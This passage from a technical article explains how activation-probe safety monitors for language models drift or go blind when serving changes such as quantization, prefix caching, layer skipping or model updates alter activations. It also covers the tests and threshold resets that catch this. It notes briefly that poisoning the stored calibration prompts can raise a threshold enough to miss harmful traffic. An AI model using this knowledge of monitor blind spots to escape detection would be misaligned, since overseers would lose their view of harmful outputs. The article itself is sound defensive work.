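The seven features include prefix caching, chunked prefill and three kinds of speculative decoding. With standard kernels, they flipped about as many answers as reordering the requests did. The 8-bit cache flipped about twice as many, although accuracy changed by only 0.13 points. *ProbeX* found that an 8-bit cache preserved its probes' AUROC, but a similar number of verdicts could still have changed.

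One repeated run isn't enough to estimate the noise floor. The three pairs of restarted runs differed on 25 to 62 answers, and when Rane used the pair with the fewest differences as the floor, the test rejected an unchanged configuration. Rane recommends at least three reference runs, some with reordered requests.

Batch-invariant kernels make a noise floor unnecessary, because every flip then comes from the serving change. They slowed Rane's small model by about 4%, but Xin and colleagues found that vLLM's version made larger models several times slower. Even the larger slowdown is tolerable in a test that runs once per release. A final run with the deployed kernels is still necessary, because those are the ones that serve users.

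When a verdict flips because the reply changed, both verdicts can be right, so somebody has to judge both replies.

### How many examples a test needs

Suppose a replay of n independent examples produces no flips. If the true flip rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A bound of 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 examples with no flips. Rane's 3,380 identical replies give a bound of 0.09%. With n examples, one flip raises the bound to about 4.7/n and three flips raise it to 7.8/n, so three flips in 3,000 examples are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.26%.

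The examples have to be independent. Khatri found no flips in 201,960 fp32 evaluations, but these came from many probes judging the same roughly 1,800 texts. For a new text, a bound of about 0.17% on the flip rate is safer than the 0.0015% that comes from counting every evaluation as independent.

A bound of 0.1% may also be too loose. If a monitor flags 0.1% of harmless texts and a serving change pushes another 0.1% over the threshold, false alarms double. A test on 3,000 harmless texts would still have about a 5% chance of finding no flips.

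Measuring the false-positive rate itself takes far more text. With N harmless texts and a rate of f, the monitor raises about N·f false alarms, and this count varies randomly by about √(N·f). Estimating the rate to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 false alarms:

| False-positive rate | False alarms in 3,000 harmless texts | Harmless texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | about 860 |
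| 1% | 30 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3 | about 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | about 960,000 |

A paired test, which runs the same texts through both configurations, needs fewer texts to detect a change than a test on separate samples, because texts with the same verdict in both configurations cancel out. Suppose 100 of 100,000 harmless texts trigger an alarm under the old configuration. Under the new one, five of those no longer do and ten others now do, for a total of 105. The increase is 5, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(10 + 5), or about 8. With two separate samples of 100,000 texts, the margin would be 1.96 × √(100 + 105), or about 28.

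Ordinary traffic can supply the harmless texts, but at strict thresholds somebody has to review the flagged requests, because some may be harmful. If 0.01% of requests are harmful and the monitor flags 0.1% of all requests, up to a tenth of the flags are correct.

The engineer can also pick texts whose old scores lie near the threshold, where small perturbations cause flips. Rane found a similar pattern in the model's answers, where 70% of the flips from the exact features came from the 10% of questions with the closest choice between tokens. A near-threshold sample finds such flips quickly, but it can't bound the overall flip rate. It would also miss a clearly harmful text that loses most of its score because the server skipped a layer.

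### Measure recall at the deployed false-positive rate

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the monitor flags. It means little without the false-positive rate, because lowering the threshold raises both. With 500 harmful texts and a recall of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, show why AUROC is no substitute. They froze linear probes along with thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later release or a further-trained version. These were their two most extreme results:

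| Update | False-positive rate | Recall, old threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1.01% → 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | Fell to 5.5% of its old value | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

With the threshold reset to flag 1% of harmless prompts again, recall in the first case was 35.1%, lower than before the update. Without the reset, recall seemed to have doubled. Across the 18 cases, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 and at least halved in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

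After a serving change, an engineer should report the monitor's recall at two thresholds. Recall and the false-positive rate at the old threshold show how the monitor would perform if deployed unchanged. The engineer should then reset the threshold to give the target false-positive rate and measure recall again, to see how much of the signal the probe can still use.

New model releases are a harsher test than most serving changes. Shire and Kim also ran the same Mistral weights on two types of GPU, which is closer to a serving change. The activations were bit-for-bit identical at only 1 of 17 layers, but the false-positive rate stayed within 0.3% of its old value.

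### Screening without new labels

Shire and Kim propose a quick check that uses only stored harmless prompts. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores before and after the change, treats the scores as normally distributed, and estimates how much the false-positive rate has grown:

G = P(Z > (τ − μ_new)/σ_new) / P(Z > (τ − μ_old)/σ_old),

where Z is a standard normal variable and τ is the threshold. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the old scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which flags 1%. If the mean rises to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the estimated rate is 2.7% and the check raises an alarm, although neither shift looks dramatic.

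Over 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the check flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and it did not flag 90% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 2% of the cases with such a change. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula, flagging 94% of the cases with such a change and leaving 89% of the others unflagged, so a team with a large set of prompts hardly needs the formula. The formula could help when the threshold is set for a 0.1% false-positive rate, where 1,000 prompts produce about one alarm, but only if the scores follow a normal curve that far into the tail.

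*ProbeX* uses a different check, which it calls calibration retention. The engineer computes a fresh difference of means v between harmful and harmless texts in the new configuration. The check compares its direction with the frozen probe's weight vector w, relative to the same comparison in bf16:

retention = cos(w, v_new) / cos(w, v_bf16).

A value near 1 means the two classes still differ along the probe's direction about as much as before, while a value near 0 means they now differ along other directions. *ProbeX* tested this check only on quantized models, where it separated the broken probes from the intact ones without error in 53 tests. This evidence is limited because the developer validated the check on the same tests that had suggested it, and the only breakage came from crude 4-bit rounding of one fragile probe.

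The check needs previously labelled texts but no new labels. A team with such texts can score them with the frozen probe and measure the lost recall directly.

The two checks also miss different faults. If a serving change adds the same vector to every activation, the difference of means doesn't change and retention stays at 1, even though every score has moved relative to the threshold. The estimated-rate check would catch that shift, but it uses no harmful texts, so it would miss a skipped layer that lowers only their scores. Techniques that skip computation therefore require a recall test on labelled harmful texts.

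### Which test detects which failure

| Serving change | Likely failure | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| New engine or hook | Wrong tensor or layer | Token-by-token comparison with a reference implementation |
| Batch size or 16-bit format | Small noise, different replies | Replay for the noise, free generation against a noise floor for the replies |
| Quantized weights | Repeatable drift, worst with crude rounding | Replay at each probe's own layer, then recall at the target rate |
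| New engine for a mixture-of-experts model | Different experts, a few large errors | Replay with and without the recorded routing |
| Fewer, merged or pruned experts | Drift, changed replies | Recall on harmful texts, free generation |
| Expert capacity limits | Missing expert outputs under load | Replay of the same text under light and heavy load |
| Activation sparsity | Loss of weak signals | Replay through decode with the mask on and off |
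| Early exit or layer skipping | No activation, or a copied one | Coverage count at the probe's layer, then recall |
| Exact speculative decoding | Scores from discarded drafts | Replay with deliberately wrong drafts |
| Relaxed acceptance rule | Longer or different replies | Free generation, false-positive rate on the new replies |
| New draft head | A speculative probe reads unfamiliar states | Recall of that probe with the new head |
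| Prefix caching | No activations for cached tokens | Coverage count on a prompt sent twice |
| Cache eviction or low-bit cache | Later tokens lose earlier evidence | Long prompts with the harmful text near the start |
| Steering with a shared cache | Steered entries in unsteered requests | The same prompt with and without steering, in both orders |

### Reset the threshold first

If the probe still ranks texts well but flags too many or too few, a new threshold is enough. The engineer scores stored harmless prompts in the new configuration and picks the threshold that flags the target share. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, Shire and Kim brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine cases they tested. They averaged over many random splits of the data. With a single set of 1,000 prompts, the threshold falls near the tenth-highest score,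 so its false-positive rate can easily miss the target by a third.

The harmless prompts should resemble the monitor's real traffic. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) found that a threshold chosen using one kind of harmless prompt caused extra false alarms on another. Access to the stored prompts should also be restricted, because someone who adds a few harmful prompts can raise the threshold so high that the monitor misses harmful traffic.

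Unlabelled live traffic is a riskier reference. One method keeps the share of flagged traffic constant across the change, which works only if the share of harmful requests also stays constant. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, recall on one dataset fell to between 20% and 23%, about half its level before the update.

Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears texts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest, which can be fewer than 10% of texts, to a language model. Drift in the probe's scores changes both the verdicts and the number of texts the language model reads, so both thresholds need resetting.

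### Realign or retrain

When the ranking itself has suffered, the engineer can try to map the new activations back to the old ones. Duan fits such a map for each model, update and layer, using unlabelled texts, but doesn't specify the fitting method. A common choice is orthogonal Procrustes, which looks for the best rotation or reflection:

1. Run the same unlabelled texts through both configurations and record the activations at the probe's read point.
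2. Subtract the mean activation of each configuration, μ_old and μ_new.
3. Multiply each centred old activation, as a column, by its centred new counterpart, as a row. Add up the resulting matrices to get M.
4. Factor M as UΣVᵀ with a singular value decomposition, and set R = UVᵀ. No other rotation or reflection brings the new activations closer to the old ones in total squared distance.
5. Score a new activation h as w·(R(h − μ_new) + μ_old) + b.

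The engineer can fold the map into the probe. The new weight vector is w′ = Rᵀw and the new bias is b′ = b + w·μ_old − w′·μ_new, so the server still computes a single dot product.

Of the 216 combinations Duan tested, 105 needed no repair. Realignment, the first in a series of repairs ending with full retraining, fixed the other 111: 51 privacy probes, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and 9 for refusal. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. That threshold is low, but actual recovery was much better. Repaired privacy probes reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and mismatched pairs of texts made the probes worse, so the benefit came from the correct pairing.

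The repair tests seem to have covered only fine-tuning, and they used AUROC as the measure of success. Shire and Kim found that realignment often left the false-positive rate wrong. The rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a ridge map, which can stretch and shrink activations as well as rotate them, and in 13 with Procrustes. A realigned probe therefore needs a new threshold too.

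A map that fits the unlabelled texts more closely doesn't necessarily transfer the probe better. Alpman and Altun moved probes between six different models using 600 ordinary sentences. Flexible maps reproduced the activations more accurately than Procrustes but transferred the probes less well, because they shrank some directions more than others. The text used to fit the map also matters. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), sentiment probes transferred after alignment on film reviews, but safety monitors didn't until the alignment used safety-related text.

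Realignment also corrects only errors that repeat. Batching noise changes with the load, so a fixed map can't remove it, and no map can restore a signal that the server never computed. Realignment may help with quantization or fewer experts, but none of these experiments tested it on serving techniques that skip or reroute computation.

Alpman and Altun conclude that retraining is usually better than realignment when the original labelled texts are still available, since retraining takes few resources. Realignment is then mainly for teams that have deleted those texts or can't use them for privacy reasons.

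### Probes that read distances

In October 2026, Bakker and Louizos proposed training a different kind of probe from the start. They choose a fixed set of reference texts a₁ to a_k, called anchors, and describe each new text x by the angles between its activation and theirs:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(a_k))].

The probe takes these k angles as input instead of the activation. A local version uses one layer, while a global version first joins the activations of several layers into one vector. To use the method with an existing probe, an operator has to retrain the probe on the angles.

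They tested probes for unsafe prompts on two models after fine-tuning with LoRA and QLoRA. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points:

| Model | Standard probe | Local anchors | Global anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −8.0 to −9.8 | −4.0 to −7.4 | −3.3 to −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.8 to −8.1 | −6.5 to −13.0 | −0.1 to −1.2 |

Global anchors helped in every test, but local anchors did worse than a standard probe on the 7B model. As with quantization, much of the benefit may come from reading six layers instead of one.

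These results use anchor activations computed before the update. Recomputing them afterwards had mixed effects, though in theory it should help because a rotation of all activations leaves the angles between them unchanged. It reduced the worst local loss on the 7B model from 13.0 points to 6.7 but made some global probes worse. On the 3B model, with the larger of two fine-tuning sets, the global loss grew from 3.3 to 5.8 points with QLoRA and from 3.6 to 6.5 with LoRA.

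The staleness tests covered only quantization and fine-tuning, but a test across models gives some reason for caution with mixture-of-experts models. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a maths solution would turn out correct scored 52.4% AUROC on gpt-oss-20b, barely above chance, while a probe trained on that model reached 78.7%. Bakker and Louizos suggest that expert routing may have contributed, but their comparison can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the models. A global probe is also poorly suited to early exit because it reads every layer, and early exit skips the later ones.

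### Watch live traffic

Test traffic never matches real traffic exactly, so an operator should first send a small random share of real requests to the new configuration. The operator should measure coverage, the share of requests flagged, the share escalated to a second model, and the distribution of scores, each broken down by server load.

Even a small drift shows up quickly in the flag rate. The drift in the earlier example raised the rate from 0.1% to about 0.14%, so 100,000 requests would produce 140 flags, when the normal count is about 100, give or take 20 by chance. A wave of attacks would also raise the count, so the baseline should be requests that the old configuration handled in the same hours.

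Lost recall is harder to notice, because harmful requests are rare and nobody knows how many the monitor missed. The operator can regularly send stored harmful prompts through the live server and count how many the monitor flags. Each kind of harm should be counted separately, since a monitor can stop detecting one kind while its overall figures stay the same.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues calibrate an alarm threshold with risk control, a statistical method that bounds the rate of a chosen error. Their monitor uses signals from an external model, but the method could also set a probe's threshold. The bound holds only if the calibration data resemble the deployed traffic. Shire and Kim point out that scores from before an update may not, so the operator would need fresh scores from the new configuration.

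### Retest every change, or only the risky ones

Duan tested whether a team could predict which monitors an update would damage before testing the updated model. The predictor used information such as the type of update, the probe's layer and original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes lay. Duan compared it with simple averages from past results, such as the typical loss for that update and layer.

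The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of losses is exactly right. When Duan held out a whole family of updates from training, the correlation was 0.72 for the predictor and 0.58 for the best average. For an unseen model, the predictor's lead was only 0.03, below the 0.05 margin Duan had set in advance. A team able to recheck only 30% of its monitors would have caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by following the predictor.

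The predictor was trained only on quantization and fine-tuning, so its rankings may not hold for early exit or cache eviction. It also saves less work than one would expect from the figures, because several probes can score the same activations in one pass. Most of the work is running the model and collecting labelled texts, however many probes there are. Ranking monitors is most useful when each one needs its own test set.

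The basic tests are quick enough to run after every change. Replaying 3,000 prompts of 500 tokens each takes 1.5 million tokens of prefill, or two and a half minutes at an assumed 10,000 tokens per second. The 96,000 harmless prompts needed for a threshold of 0.1% would take about 80 minutes. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou describe a 35-minute audit for compressed caches in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They found that Mistral-7B could lose 15.2% of its refusals while perplexity rose by only 3%, and that no bit-width was safe for all eleven models they tested. Their audit covers refusals, not probes, but it shows why each model needs its own test.

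A sensible policy would be to run the coverage count and the replay after every change, however minor. Free generation and a full recall test take longer and need people to judge replies, so a team could reserve them for reply monitors, techniques that skip or reroute computation, and any change where the replay shows drift.

Kramár and colleagues at Google chose thresholds for their Gemini probes on validation data, then tested the probes against changes in the input, including long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. It is unclear whether Google or other laboratories repeat such tests when they change the serving configuration, or whether any official guidance calls for it.
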